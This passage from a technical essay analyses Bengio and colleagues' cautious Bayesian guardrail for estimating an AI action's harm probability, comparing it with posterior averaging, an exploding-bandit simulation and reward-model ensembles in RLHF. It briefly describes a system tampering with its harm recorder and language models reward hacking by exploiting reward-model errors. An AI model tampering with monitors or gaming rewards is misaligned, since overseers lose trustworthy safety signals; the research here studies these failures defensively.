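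The problem also arises when the unknown is a quantity. Suppose a crack may be anywhere from 0 to 10 millimeters long, with every length equally likely. An engineer who divides the range into ten equal steps of length gets ten hypotheses with a weight of 10% each, and with α = 0.06 all of them are in the plausible set. A colleague with the same beliefs divides the square of the length into ten equal steps instead. The smallest cracks now share one hypothesis with a weight of 32%, the largest share one with a weight of 5%, and the cut removes every crack longer than about 9 millimeters, presumably the ones most likely to cause a burst. *Relative belief inferences from decision theory* (2024) points out the same effect in estimates that pick the point of highest posterior density, which can change when someone re-expresses the unknown on another scale.

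Statisticians who compare regression models also have to deal with near-duplicates. One remedy is a "dilution prior", which dilutes the prior weight of similar models by giving the whole cluster one share and dividing it evenly among them. This suits averaging, because a cluster no longer gains weight merely by having more entries, but it causes trouble for a rule with a cut-off. *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables* (2018) examines a variable that has several exact copies. If the copies share their prior weight, a rule that considers the probability of the cluster as a whole treats the variable fairly. The median probability model puts it at a disadvantage, because it keeps a variable only if that variable's own probability passes one half, and each copy becomes less probable as the number of copies grows.

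*Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) describes a comparison in which Moser and Hofmarcher tried three priors on the same data, a uniform one and two forms of dilution prior. The predictions were about equally good, but the priors led to very different probabilities that a given variable belongs in the model. This evidence is about regressions, not guardrails, but it fits the pattern here, in which how the prior is spread affects an average less than it affects a decision about what to include.

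A related dependence arises when philosophers ask how probable something must be before a person should simply believe it. In *From Probabilities to Categorical Beliefs*, Douven and Rott discuss a rule by Lin and Kelly that discards any possibility that is too improbable relative to the most probable one. One version sets the threshold at a quarter of the highest probability. With that threshold and probabilities drawn at random, the rule discards at least one possibility in about 67% of cases when there are three possibilities and about 82% when there are four.

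### Lowering α as the list grows

Proposition 4.5 remains true when someone splits a hypothesis, because its condition, that α be less than δ times the prior weight of the true hypothesis, changes with the split. With α = 0.03 and a prior of 0.2, the true hypothesis is guaranteed to stay in the plausible set with a probability of at least 85%. After the split, each variant of hypothesis 4 has a prior of 0.05, and if one of them is true, the guaranteed probability falls to 40%. An estimate of 0.002 therefore doesn't violate the theorem.

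To restore the 85%, the designer has to divide α by four as well, to 0.0075. This returns the variants to the plausible set but also adds hypothesis 5, so the estimate becomes 0.95 instead of the original 0.60. A lower α admits every hypothesis of similar weight, including those that nobody has split.

Proposition 3.3 avoids exact duplicates by assuming that all hypotheses make different predictions about the observations. Bengio and colleagues drop this assumption for Proposition 4.5, so the list may contain any number of hypotheses that make the same predictions. Duplicates can also arise by accident. In the paper's toy experiment, different settings of the hidden parameters can describe exactly the same behavior.

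A prior based on description length gives more detailed hypotheses lower probability. Specifying one of four variants takes two extra bits, which cuts the prior to a quarter, so α has to fall by the same factor for the plausible set to include that variant. A 100-bit hypothesis has a prior of roughly 10⁻³⁰, and a complete account of anything complicated would take far more than 100 bits. With an α small enough to include such an account, the plausible set is still finite, but the limit of 1/α members is too large to guarantee that anyone could list them.

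The designer doesn't know which hypothesis is true, so doesn't know the prior weight that α has to stay below. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, had used the same cut for a system that learns to imitate a person. They recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below the prior of the true model, but say they cannot offer general guidance on estimating that prior. In their toy example, with about half a million candidate models, they set α to 10⁻¹⁴. If all the models start with equal weight, that is about 200 million times smaller than each model's prior.

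They also suggest a way to keep α from becoming so small. The system first observes for a while without acting on its own, then uses its posterior as a new prior. If most of the wrong models make predictions clearly different from the true model's, the true model's weight usually grows quickly in this period, and a larger α is enough. This works badly when many models behave almost alike. If variants agree on every observation, their group's weight stays split among them in the same proportions, however much it grows.

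Changing how plausible hypotheses are selected only partly solves the problem of splitting. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) add hypotheses in descending order of posterior weight until they cover a chosen share of the posterior. This still ranks hypotheses individually, so splitting one into several with less weight each can change which are included. A rule is immune to splitting only if it uses the total weight behind each level of danger, regardless of how many hypotheses share that weight.

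## What safety the cautious rule buys

The cautious rule depends on how someone lists the hypotheses, but it has a guarantee that averaging lacks at the same rejection threshold. In Proposition 4.5, Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ the cautious estimate is never below the true probability of harm, at any time or for any action. The data need not be independent, so the agent's choices may affect what it observes.

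In the worked example, α = 0.03 gave only 85%. A designer who wants 99% needs an α below 0.002, which adds hypothesis 5 to the plausible set and raises the harm estimate to 0.95.

The guarantee covers all actions at once, so an agent can't get around it by proposing many actions and carrying out whichever one passes, as long as the weights and harm probabilities are exact.

### Why the true hypothesis keeps some weight

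The proof tracks 1/w, the inverse of the true hypothesis's weight. When the true hypothesis generates the data, the expected value of 1/w does not rise. Suppose the pipe is cracked and the controller initially gives that hypothesis a weight of 0.1, so 1/w is 10. On 30% of days the sensor shows a dip, which raises the weight to 0.25 and lowers 1/w to 4. On the other 70% of days the weight falls to about 0.08 and 1/w rises to about 12.57. The expected value of 1/w after one day is 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 12.57, which is still 10.

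The same cancellation happens in general. Let w* be the current weight of the true hypothesis and P*(z) the probability it gives to the next observation, z. By Bayes' rule, the inverse weight after z is

Σⱼ [ w(j) × P(z | j) ] / [ w* × P*(z) ]

The expected inverse is the sum over all z of the inverse multiplied by P*(z). P*(z) cancels, and because each hypothesis's probabilities sum to one, the sum equals 1/w*. If the true hypothesis rules out an observation that others allow, that observation drops out of the sum and the expected inverse falls below 1/w*.

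Mathematicians call a sequence that never rises in expectation a *supermartingale*. Ville's inequality limits the chance that such a sequence ever reaches a given level, provided it is never negative. *On Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Processes via Universal Gambling Strategies* (2022) describes it as the sequential counterpart of Markov's inequality. Under Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity with a mean of 10 has at most a one in ten chance of being 100 or more. Ville's inequality puts the same limit on the chance that a nonnegative supermartingale starting at 10 *ever* reaches 100. Bengio and colleagues compare the inverse weight to a share price that nobody can expect to profit from. If the price had more than a one in ten chance of rising tenfold, an investor could profit on average by buying and waiting for the rise.

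For the cracked pipe, this means the weight has at most a 10% chance of ever falling to 0.01. In general, with probability at least 1 − δ, the weight of the true hypothesis never falls below δ times its prior (Proposition 4.2). If α is below that floor, the true hypothesis always has a weight of at least α and so stays in the plausible set (Proposition 4.4, a variant of a theorem by Cohen and colleagues). Because the set then includes the true hypothesis, its highest harm probability is at least as high as the true one (Proposition 4.5).

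Nobody can raise the floor without further assumptions. In the earlier case, a first observation with a 10% chance misleads the system, and the later coin tosses can't correct it. If the true hypothesis has a prior of 1%, that observation permanently lowers its weight to 0.101%, just above the floor of 0.1%. The survey *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) also calls Ville's inequality "quite tight" in practice.

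The cautious estimate falls below the true probability of harm only if the true hypothesis leaves the plausible set and no remaining hypothesis assigns harm at least as high a probability. The bound can therefore hold more often than the theorem guarantees, as it did in the paper's simulation for larger values of α. But when it fails, it may fail permanently, as in the coin-toss example. If many copies of a system learn from the same data, the bound fails for all of them at once.

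The floor also helps when the data can never distinguish between two hypotheses, such as one that counts the harm that occurs and one that counts the harm that the recorder shows. With a small enough α, both very probably stay in the plausible set as long as the recorder works. Bengio and colleagues point out that a system could use this to avoid the first act of tampering with the recorder, if the hypothesis that counts the harm that occurs treats tampering as harmful. Once the recorder has failed, the data no longer follow the true hypothesis, so the guarantee no longer holds.

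### After enough independent data

For independent draws from one distribution, Proposition 3.3 needs neither α nor δ. With probability 1, after some number of observations N, the hypothesis with the largest product of weight and harm probability, w × h, always gives a harm probability at least as high as the true hypothesis does. This is because the true hypothesis by then outweighs all the others. The selected hypothesis has no more weight than the true one but at least as large a product, so its harm probability can't be lower.

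But nobody can tell when N has passed. If the pipe is cracked, the log odds shift toward the true hypothesis by about 0.15 a day on average, which makes up for its low starting weight of 0.1 in about two weeks. If the rival hypothesis predicted dips on 29% of days instead of 10%, the average shift would be about 0.00024 a day, and closing the same gap would take about 25 years. The wait depends on how closely the rivals resemble the true hypothesis, so a designer who doesn't know the true hypothesis can't calculate it.

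### Right on average, or right for each possible truth

Averaging, by contrast, gives an estimate that is right only across all the hypotheses taken together. Suppose we draw a hypothesis at random from the prior, use it to generate data, and repeat this many times. Among the runs that produce the data in the worked example, the action causes harm in about 3.5%, as the average predicts. But hypothesis 4 is true in 4% of those runs, and in these the action causes harm 60% of the time while the guardrail's estimate is still 3.5%.

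For each hypothesis with a prior above α/δ, the cautious rule guarantees that if that hypothesis is true, the chance that the data will ever lead the guardrail to underestimate harm is at most δ.

A guarantee that holds on average over possible truths can be much weaker for a particular truth. If a statement fails with probability ε on average over truths drawn from the prior, it may fail with probability up to ε/p when the truth is a hypothesis with prior p. A guarantee that fails once in a thousand times on average could therefore fail every time for a hypothesis with a prior of 0.001. The guarantee carries over without loss only if the failure probability is zero. Bengio and colleagues rely on this zero-probability case to prove the result for independent data. They start from a theorem by Doob that holds with probability 1 when the truth is drawn from the prior. The hypotheses for which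 it fails have a total prior weight of zero, so it holds for every hypothesis with positive weight.

Only one hypothesis is true, and it wasn't drawn from a prior that a designer chose for convenience. Grünwald (2023) argues in *The E-Posterior* that people can trust a Bayesian risk estimate only if they fully believe the prior, and that in practice they nearly always use priors that don't express their beliefs. In an extreme example, an experimenter estimates the mean of a normal distribution by the sample average, and the loss is the squared error times the number of observations. With a standard flat prior, the posterior puts the expected loss at exactly 1, no matter when the experimenter stops. But the actual loss fluctuates and eventually exceeds any given number, so an experimenter who stops when it first passes 1,000 will always lose at least 1,000.

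Following this stopping rule requires knowing the true mean, and it is impossible to draw a true mean at random from a flat prior over all numbers. The example still shows that, for a given true mean, a posterior estimate can fall short by any amount.

Grünwald proposes bounds that become loose rather than wrong when the prior is bad. Instead of averaging, one version multiplies each hypothesis's loss by the ratio of its posterior weight to its prior weight and takes the largest result. In the worked example, with harm as the loss, that is (0.04 / 0.2) × 0.60, or 0.12. Whichever hypothesis is true, the true loss divided by this bound averages at most 1 over the possible data. A bound that holds with probability 90% requires dividing by 0.1, which gives 1.2, the same uninformative figure as in Proposition 4.3, because all the priors here are equal.

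A guarantee that holds whichever hypothesis is true also has a weakness. It describes how the rule performs over all the data that might come in, so it doesn't give the probability that a particular estimate is high enough. Only someone who trusts the posterior can put a figure on that. In the worked example with α = 0.03, the guarantee is 85%, but the posterior probability of an underestimate is only 1%. This is the probability of hypothesis 5, the only one that predicts more harm than the cautious estimate of 0.60.

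The 2026 guarantee by Bengio and colleagues, which is relative to the posterior, is closer to what averaging promises.

### Averaging with a lower threshold

Averaging can match the cautious rule's guarantee if the designer lowers the rejection threshold. The following derivation is not in the 2024 paper, although Proposition 4.3 comes close to it. Let w* and h* be the weight and harm probability of the true hypothesis. The average is a sum of terms that are never negative, and one of them is w* × h*. Therefore

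average ≥ w* × h*

If w* is at least α, it follows that

h* ≤ average / α

A guardrail that refuses every action whose average exceeds α × C thus allows only actions whose true harm probability is at most C. The derivation assumes only that the true hypothesis has weight at least α, which Proposition 4.2 ensures with the same δ as for the cautious rule.

With α = 0.03 and C = 0.05, the lowered threshold is α × C = 0.0015. A simple cautious rule takes the highest risk under any hypothesis with a weight of at least α, and refuses the action if that risk is above C. Averaging with the lowered threshold refuses everything this rule would refuse, because a hypothesis with that much weight and a risk above C contributes more than α × C to the average by itself. But averaging now also refuses an action with a risk of 0.002 under every hypothesis, far below the 0.05 that the designer is willing to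 accept.

The joint test falls between the two in strictness. It refuses an action when the largest product w × h exceeds α × C. By the same argument, it has the same guarantee, and it is never stricter than averaging with the lowered threshold. The table compares the rules for three actions, using the posterior weights from the worked example. Every rule except the one in the first column of verdicts has the guarantee.

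| Harm probability of the action | Average, limit 0.05 | Average, limit 0.0015 | Largest product, limit 0.0015 | Cautious rule, limit 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 under every hypothesis | Allow | Refuse | Allow | Allow |
| 0.024 under every hypothesis | Allow | Refuse | Refuse | Allow |
| 0.60 under hypothesis 4, zero under the others | Allow | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

The second and third actions have the same average, 0.024, so averaging treats them alike whatever the threshold. The cautious rule allows the one to which every hypothesis assigns a fairly low risk and refuses the one to which a credible hypothesis assigns a high risk. It can therefore give the same guarantee as averaging while refusing fewer actions on which the hypotheses agree. This matters to someone who wants the true risk to be at most 5% whichever hypothesis is true, but not to someone who only wants to minimize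 the expected loss from a single action, since both actions are equally bad by that measure.

The difference grows as α shrinks. With α = 10⁻⁶, averaging needs a threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸, and few real-world actions are that safe. The cautious rule can keep its threshold at 0.05, although a smaller α also admits more hypotheses that might assign a harm probability above it.

The full cautious rule, with its running total, can refuse an action that averaging with the lowered threshold allows. In the earlier case of a thousand equally weighted hypotheses, suppose one of the 33 in the plausible set predicts certain harm and all the others predict none. The average is 0.001, below the lowered threshold of 0.0015, so averaging allows the action, but the cautious rule refuses it. These refusals don't strengthen the guarantee, because the proof relies only on hypotheses with a weight of at least α.

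Splitting a hypothesis into variants also affects averaging less than it affects the cautious rule. If hypothesis 4 is split into four variants that predict the same data and the same harm, their combined weight behaves just like the original's, and the average includes all of it. If one of the variants is true, the threshold of 0.0015 still gives the 85% guarantee, whereas the cautious rule requires an α four times smaller for the same guarantee.

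### A prior weight that nobody knows

Both rules need an α that suits the prior weight of the true hypothesis, which the designer doesn't know. The designer can instead start from a given α, which provides protection whenever the true hypothesis has a prior above α/δ. With α = 0.03 and δ = 0.05, that prior has to be above 0.6, and at most one hypothesis can have a prior that high.

Under the prior based on description length, a 100-bit hypothesis needs an α below δ × 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻³² for δ = 0.05. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% only divides that bound by 50, which is less than adding six bits to the hypothesis would.

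An α this small makes false alarms very easy. Suppose the data have given the true hypothesis nearly all the weight. Someone could copy that hypothesis and add the exception that one particular untried action will cause a disaster. The copy fits the data just as well, so it loses weight only for its extra length. If the exception takes 40 bits, the copy has a weight of about 10⁻¹², far above the cut-off, and the guardrail blocks the action. It would also block any other untried action that such an exception can single out in about 100 bits or fewer.

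Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could help by demonstrating harmless behavior, which would provide evidence against some of these exceptions.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, avoid guessing the prior of the true hypothesis by keeping every hypothesis whose posterior weight is more than δ times its own prior weight. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true hypothesis then stays in the set at all times, whatever its prior, as long as that prior is above zero. In one of their examples, someone draws balls from an urn that holds 650 green and 350 red ones, and after 61 draws can conclude with 95% confidence that most are green. A badly chosen prior makes the set larger but does not invalidate it.

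In a guardrail, this cut would also withstand the splitting that defeats a cut on posterior weight alone, because variants that predict the same data have the same ratio of posterior to prior. With δ = 0.15, the set in the worked example contains the first four hypotheses. After hypothesis 4 is split, the set contains all of its variants and still leaves out hypothesis 5, so the estimate remains 0.60.

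But comparing each hypothesis with its own prior removes the penalty for complexity. A copy of the true hypothesis with an exception added would always stay in the set, however long the exception was. If the list included such an exception for every untried action, the guardrail would refuse every untried action. The urn example avoids this problem because its only hypotheses are the possible numbers of green balls. A guardrail with a very rich list of hypotheses seems to need some cutoff on complexity, and choosing α amounts to deciding how complicated a danger has to be before the guardrail may ignore it.

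No choice of α helps if the true hypothesis has a prior weight of zero, because Bayes' rule can't raise a zero weight. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a fair coin and two candidate hypotheses that are biased in opposite directions. If one predicts 60% heads, the other predicts 40%, and they start with equal weight, then each head multiplies the odds in favor of the first by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 55 heads in 100 tosses, an ordinary result for a fair coin, the first hypothesis has a weight of about 98%.

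However many times the coin is tossed, the weight of each hypothesis keeps coming arbitrarily close to both zero and one. With α = 0.03, the second hypothesis is outside the plausible set after those 55 heads. If it was the only one that predicted danger, the guardrail would now allow the action because of chance. Bengio and colleagues hope that bounds based on partial explanations could remove the need for a single hypothesis that is right about everything, but they have not derived such bounds.

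### From one action to many

Even when all the conditions hold, the rejection threshold limits the risk of each action, and these risks add up. Bengio and colleagues calculate that with a harm probability of 0.1 at each of 25 steps, the chance of harm at some point is

1 − (1 − 0.1)²⁵ ≈ 0.93

If each of 25 independent steps has a 0.05 chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harm is about 0.72. If a guardrail with an exact oracle and threshold C allows n actions, the chance that any of them causes harm is at most n × C + δ. The failure probability δ is added only once because it already covers the whole run. To keep the first term at 0.05, the designer must set C to 0.002 for 25 steps and 5 × 10⁻⁸ for a million. At the lower threshold, the guardrail would refuse any action to which even one plausible hypothesis assigns a harm probability above one in 20 million, including actions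 with small, ordinary risks that nobody disputes.

These figures are for the case where every action is as risky as the threshold allows. A designer could instead set a risk budget for the whole deployment, subtract the cautious estimate of each action's harm probability from it, and stop the system before the budget runs out. A budget of 0.05 would limit the total risk to 0.05 + δ, however many actions the system took, and very safe actions would use little of the budget. But the cautious rule often overestimates harm, so the system might have to stop long before the true risk reached 0.05.

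## Experiments that compare the average with the worst case

How much the cautious rule overestimates harm, and what is lost as a result, depends on the problem. Bengio and colleagues tested the rule in a simulation of a slot machine that explodes if it pays out too much.

### The exploding bandit

In a *bandit* problem, a standard test in reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly picks one of several arms and receives a reward. This bandit has ten arms, and the agent can see which of ten features each arm has. A hidden list of ten bits determines which features are rewarded. An arm's mean reward is the number of rewarded features it has, and each pull adds random noise with a variance of 1. Each of the 2¹⁰ (1,024) possible lists is one hypothesis, and the agent starts by giving them all equal weight.

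If a reward exceeds a fixed limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends. Otherwise, the episode ends after 25 pulls or when the guardrail refuses all ten arms. The agent is about 1.65 times as likely to pull one arm as another if the first arm's expected reward is one point higher. The arms with the highest expected rewards are also the most likely to cause an explosion. Bengio and colleagues intended this to model cases where profit conflicts with safety.

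The limit is the expected mean reward of the best of the ten arms, which is about 4.1. Each arm's risk follows from this limit.

| Mean reward of the arm | Share of all arms | Chance of an explosion per pull |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | Below 0.01% |
| 1 | 19% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 28% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 25% | 13% |
| 4 | 15% | 45% |
| 5 or more | 8% | 81% or more |

The researchers compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes, at several rejection thresholds C. The first used posterior averaging, and the second used the cautious rule with various values of α. The third used the test from Proposition 3.3, which picks the hypothesis with the largest product of weight and harm probability. The fourth used the harm probability under the true hypothesis, which a real guardrail would not know.

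The cheating guardrail had almost no deaths when C was small but many at C = 0.1. As the table shows, this is because that threshold allows arms with a mean reward of up to 2, and 25 pulls of an arm with a 1.7% risk end in an explosion about 35% of the time. Averaging had no deaths at small C, but at larger C it had frequent deaths and generally earned less reward than the cheating guardrail.

The results for the cautious rule depended strongly on α. With α close to 0, the rule blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward, even at the larger values of C. With α close to 1, the rule rarely blocked anything and the agent often died. Reward rose with α up to a point, but at C = 0.1 and high α the agent died so early that it earned less. At intermediate values of α, the cautious rule performed much like averaging, sometimes with more deaths and less reward, and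 sometimes with fewer deaths and more reward.

This experiment gives no general reason to prefer the cautious rule to averaging, because a designer could make the agent safer either by lowering α or by averaging with a lower C.

### Why a small α refuses so much

Some of these results follow from the starting weights, which are 1/1,024 for every hypothesis. Before the first pull, an arm's estimated risk therefore depends only on how many features it has, since any of them might yield a reward.

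| Features of the arm | Average over all hypotheses | Highest risk under any hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.017 |
| 3 | 0.023 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.068 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.81 |

With C = 0.1, averaging allows arms with up to four features. If α is at most 1/1,024, the plausible set contains every hypothesis, and the cautious rule allows only arms with up to two features. In about 57% of episodes, none of the ten arms has two features or fewer, so the guardrail refuses them all and the episode ends before the agent pulls an arm. Under averaging, this happens in fewer than 1% of episodes.

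The guardrail based on Proposition 3.3 was about as conservative as the cautious rule with a low α. This is also partly due to the starting weights. When all the weights are equal, the hypothesis with the largest product of weight and harm probability is the one that predicts the most harm. The simulation also violates the proposition's assumptions of independent data and distinct hypotheses.

The table also suggests why the agent died more often with averaging than with the cheating guardrail at the same C. The cheating guardrail uses each arm's true risk, and no arm has a risk between 1.7% and 13%, so at C = 0.1 it never allows a pull with a risk above 1.7%. An averaged estimate can fall between those two values. On the first pull, averaging allows an arm with an estimated risk of 6.8%, and some arms with that estimate have a true risk of 45%.

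At larger α, the guardrail's first decisions depend partly on chance. With α = 0.1, they depend on which ten of the 1,024 lists the tie-break puts first.

### When the proven bound is empty

In this simulation the true hypothesis has a prior of 1/1,024, so the guaranteed probability that the cautious estimate is always high enough is

1 − α / (1/1,024) = 1 − 1,024 × α

This is zero or less unless α is below about 0.001, so at larger values the theorem gives no guarantee for the guardrail, however well it performs. A 90% guarantee needs an α of about 0.0001, and a 99% guarantee needs about 0.00001. With a uniform prior, any α small enough to give a guarantee also puts every hypothesis in the plausible set at the start, however many there are. A hypothesis can drop out later, but for a 90% guarantee its weight must fall below a tenth of its starting value.

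Bengio and colleagues also measured how often the cautious estimate was high enough, using another 10,000 episodes in which the agent pulled arms at random, with no refusals and no deaths. For larger values of α, the estimate was high enough much more often than the bound requires. This good overall figure came from the less dangerous actions, and for actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, the estimate was usually too low.

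The overall figure is easy to misread because only about 22% of the arms have a risk of 45% or more. A guardrail could underestimate the risk of every one of these arms, overestimate the risk of all the others, and still be "high enough" 78% of the time. When α is close to 1, the estimate comes from a single hypothesis, and while there is little data, that hypothesis will tend to give an unusually rewarding arm a more ordinary payout.

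The figure of 0.5 probably comes from the original design. In the August 2024 version of the paper, the explosion limit was the mean reward of the best arm in that episode, so the most dangerous arm always had a risk of exactly 0.5. With the later limit of about 4.1, the value nearest to 0.5 is 0.45. With the earlier limit, the agent died only slightly more often with averaging than with the cheating guardrail at larger C, but with the later limit it died frequently with averaging. How well averaging does in this simulation therefore seems to depend on the choice of explosion limit.

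### A test that suits averaging

The simulation draws each hidden list from the same uniform distribution that the agent uses as its prior, so across many episodes the posterior weights are exactly right and averaging is calibrated. With only 1,024 hypotheses, a computer can calculate the weights exactly, without sampling or a neural network. The agent can't gain by looking for arms whose harm probability the guardrail underestimates, because an estimate that already uses all the available evidence stays calibrated whichever arm the agent picks.

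The cautious rule is meant for a different situation, in which the designer may have given the true hypothesis too little prior weight. To test the rule in that situation, the simulation could draw the hidden lists mostly from a group that the agent's prior gives little weight, such as lists in which nearly every feature gives reward. Averaging would then underestimate the danger at first, and the experiment could show how small α has to be for the cautious rule to avoid this and how much reward the agent loses as a result.

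### Mean or minimum over reward models

Researchers have faced a similar choice when training language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. A reward model learns from people's preferences between pairs of responses, and the language model then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If training goes too far, the scores keep rising while the true quality falls. This is called *overoptimization*, or *reward hacking* when the language model exploits errors in the reward model.

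A common remedy is to train an *ensemble* of reward models with different random seeds and use either their mean score or their lowest score as the reward. Suppose one response gets scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6 from five models, and another gets 1.5 from all of them. The first has the higher mean, 2 against 1.5, but the second has the higher minimum, 1.5 against 1. If the score of 6 is an error, using the mean rewards the language model for exploiting it. Taking the lowest reward corresponds to taking the highest harm probability, except that there is no α to exclude implausible models.

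In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared the mean of five reward models' scores with the minimum, and with the mean minus a penalty for the scores' variance. A "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judgement and labelled the preference data for the much smaller reward models, most of which had 44 million. In some runs the researchers flipped 25% of the labels, because human raters often disagree at about that rate.

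The first experiments used *best-of-n* sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. With clean labels, all three methods improved the final gold score by up to about 30% compared with single reward models, and none of them overoptimized. With noisy labels, the improvement was up to about 75%, but the mean overoptimized, while the minimum and the variance penalty did not, even when choosing from 12,500 responses.

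In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization, but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty of 0.01 for moving away from the original language model. With a single reward model, that penalty had to be 0.2 to eliminate overoptimization, which made the results considerably worse.

Coste and colleagues also measured how much the five reward models disagreed. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold when the language model trained on the mean score, but only by about 20% when it trained with the variance penalty. This fits the paper's explanation that a language model trained on the mean learns to exploit whichever reward model scores too high.

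### When the mean does better

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data and found less benefit from caution. They trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then turned each into five reward models for every task. The 25 reward models for a given task and size were almost equally accurate on new data of the same kind, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points.

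Equally accurate models still disagreed about which response was best in new cases, just as hypotheses that fit the same data can. When two of the largest models, built on different pretrained models, each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose the same one only 40% of the time. Two that shared a pretrained model agreed 57% of the time.

The next table shows results for best-of-n sampling with ensembles whose members came from different pretrained models. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the chosen response beat one from the original language model, according to a larger reward model. The value of n was 64 for summaries and 32 for assistant replies.

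| Task and size of the reward models | Single model | Mean of five | Minimum of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million parameters | 68.5% | 72.1% | 72.7% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 85.0% | 84.1% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Assistant replies, 220 million | 72.7% | 75.2% | 74.1% |
| Assistant replies, 770 million | 75.9% | 79.2% | 77.6% |
| Assistant replies, 3 billion | 77.9% | 81.6% | 79.2% |

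Taking the mean of the five models' scores did better than taking the minimum in five of the six rows, by 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points. The minimum was slightly ahead only for summaries scored by the smallest models, where Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that disagreement between models may be a bigger problem. Both methods beat using a single model.

The two studies do not necessarily conflict. Coste and colleagues added noise, which leads separately trained models to make different mistakes, and they selected the best of 12,500 responses rather than 64. The usual measure of how far best-of-n sampling moves away from the original model, log n − (n − 1)/n, is 8.4 for n = 12,500 and 3.2 for n = 64. With more responses to choose from, there is a greater chance that one reward model badly overrates one of them.

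Taking the minimum of several models' scores should help if the models disagree more about the responses they overrate. If five scores are normally distributed around a common value, the lowest is on average 1.16 standard deviations below it, so taking the minimum is much like taking the mean and subtracting a penalty for disagreement. If the models disagree equally about all responses, the penalty is the same for each, and taking the minimum only adds noise. The minimum of five such scores varies about 1.5 times as much as their mean, so it ranks responses less reliably.

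The minimum also works poorly when the reward models' scores have different baselines. Preference data show only how much better one response to a prompt is than another, so a reward model can add any constant to all its scores for that prompt without fitting the data any worse. If one model in the ensemble scores everything two points lower than the others, it will usually set the minimum, and the others will hardly matter. Such a shift doesn't change how the mean ranks the responses. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore trained their models to keep the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero. Harm probabilities don't need this correction because they already share a scale from 0 to 1.

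### Errors that every member shares

Neither method helps when all the reward models make the same mistake. Eisenstein and colleagues found several such cases after reinforcement learning. In the data for assistant replies, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses contained lists. After training, lists appeared in roughly half the replies, both when the reward came from the whole ensemble and when it came from any one of three of its five members. Training on human preferences doubled the length of summaries, while training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and led them to omit numbers.

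The ensembles in these examples used the mean, but the minimum could not have corrected an error common to all five models, because the lowest of five inflated scores is still inflated. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles tend to underestimate uncertainty about examples far from their training data, and training moves the language model towards such examples.

Later work has given averaging a firmer theoretical basis. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a reward model is close enough to the true reward, improvements measured by the one carry over to the other, and it derives how fast averaging an ensemble closes the gap. How much averaging helps depends on how independent the errors are. If each of K models has an error with variance σ² and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the averaged error is

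σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/K]

With five independent models, the variance falls to a fifth of its original value. With a correlation of 0.5 between models, it falls only to 0.6 of that value, and no number of models can bring it below 0.5.

Designing ensembles to use less computing power can increase this correlation. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes such designs, in which the members share most of one network and differ only in their final layer or in small added components. Members that share so much are likely to share errors too. Even separate pretraining did not prevent the problems that Eisenstein and colleagues found.

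Researchers have not settled on one way to combine the scores. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) follows Coste and colleagues in taking the minimum, but does so in a method that learns from preferences without a separate reward model. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) argues that the mean is not the only correct choice, because different ways of combining the scores are sensitive to different errors.

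### How far the ensemble results apply

The reward models in an ensemble come from different random seeds, and the mean weights them equally, whereas posterior averaging weights each hypothesis by its probability. The models could all be wrong. Taking the minimum prevents overrating a response only if at least one model does not overrate it, and there is no prior or failure probability from which to estimate how likely that is.

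The minimum also falls as the ensemble grows, even if the new members add no information about the response. With five normally distributed scores, the minimum is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and with a hundred it is about 2.5 below. A guardrail built this way would become stricter whenever its developer trained more models. However, exact copies of a member leave the minimum unchanged, so using the minimum avoids the cautious rule's problem with split hypotheses.

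The studies also measured average quality, which is a poor measure of the risk of rare disasters. A two-point loss in win rate might be worth accepting to block one catastrophic action in a million, but a test on ordinary summaries and assistant replies can't show whether taking the minimum would block it.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) argues that training a reasoning model more conservatively on a fixed dataset can lead to more reward hacking when the model later learns from its own outputs. If the damage grows as a power of the conservatism setting, with an exponent above 1, each further increase in that setting does more harm than the last. In the later stage, the model maximizes the mean score from several reward models and soon finds responses that some of them score too highly but others do not. Taking the minimum would give these responses a lower score than the mean does.

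## Precedents in robust Bayesian statistics and pessimistic agents

A Bayesian answer depends on the prior, which analysts often choose for its convenient mathematical form, and another reasonable prior might give a different answer. Berger, in *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis*, defines robust Bayesian analysis as "the study of the sensitivity of Bayesian answers to uncertain inputs". Usually the analyst replaces the single prior with a class of priors, calculates the posterior answer under each one, and reports the range. Bose writes in *Bayesian robustness with shape-constrained priors and mixture priors* that a small range means the answer is robust.

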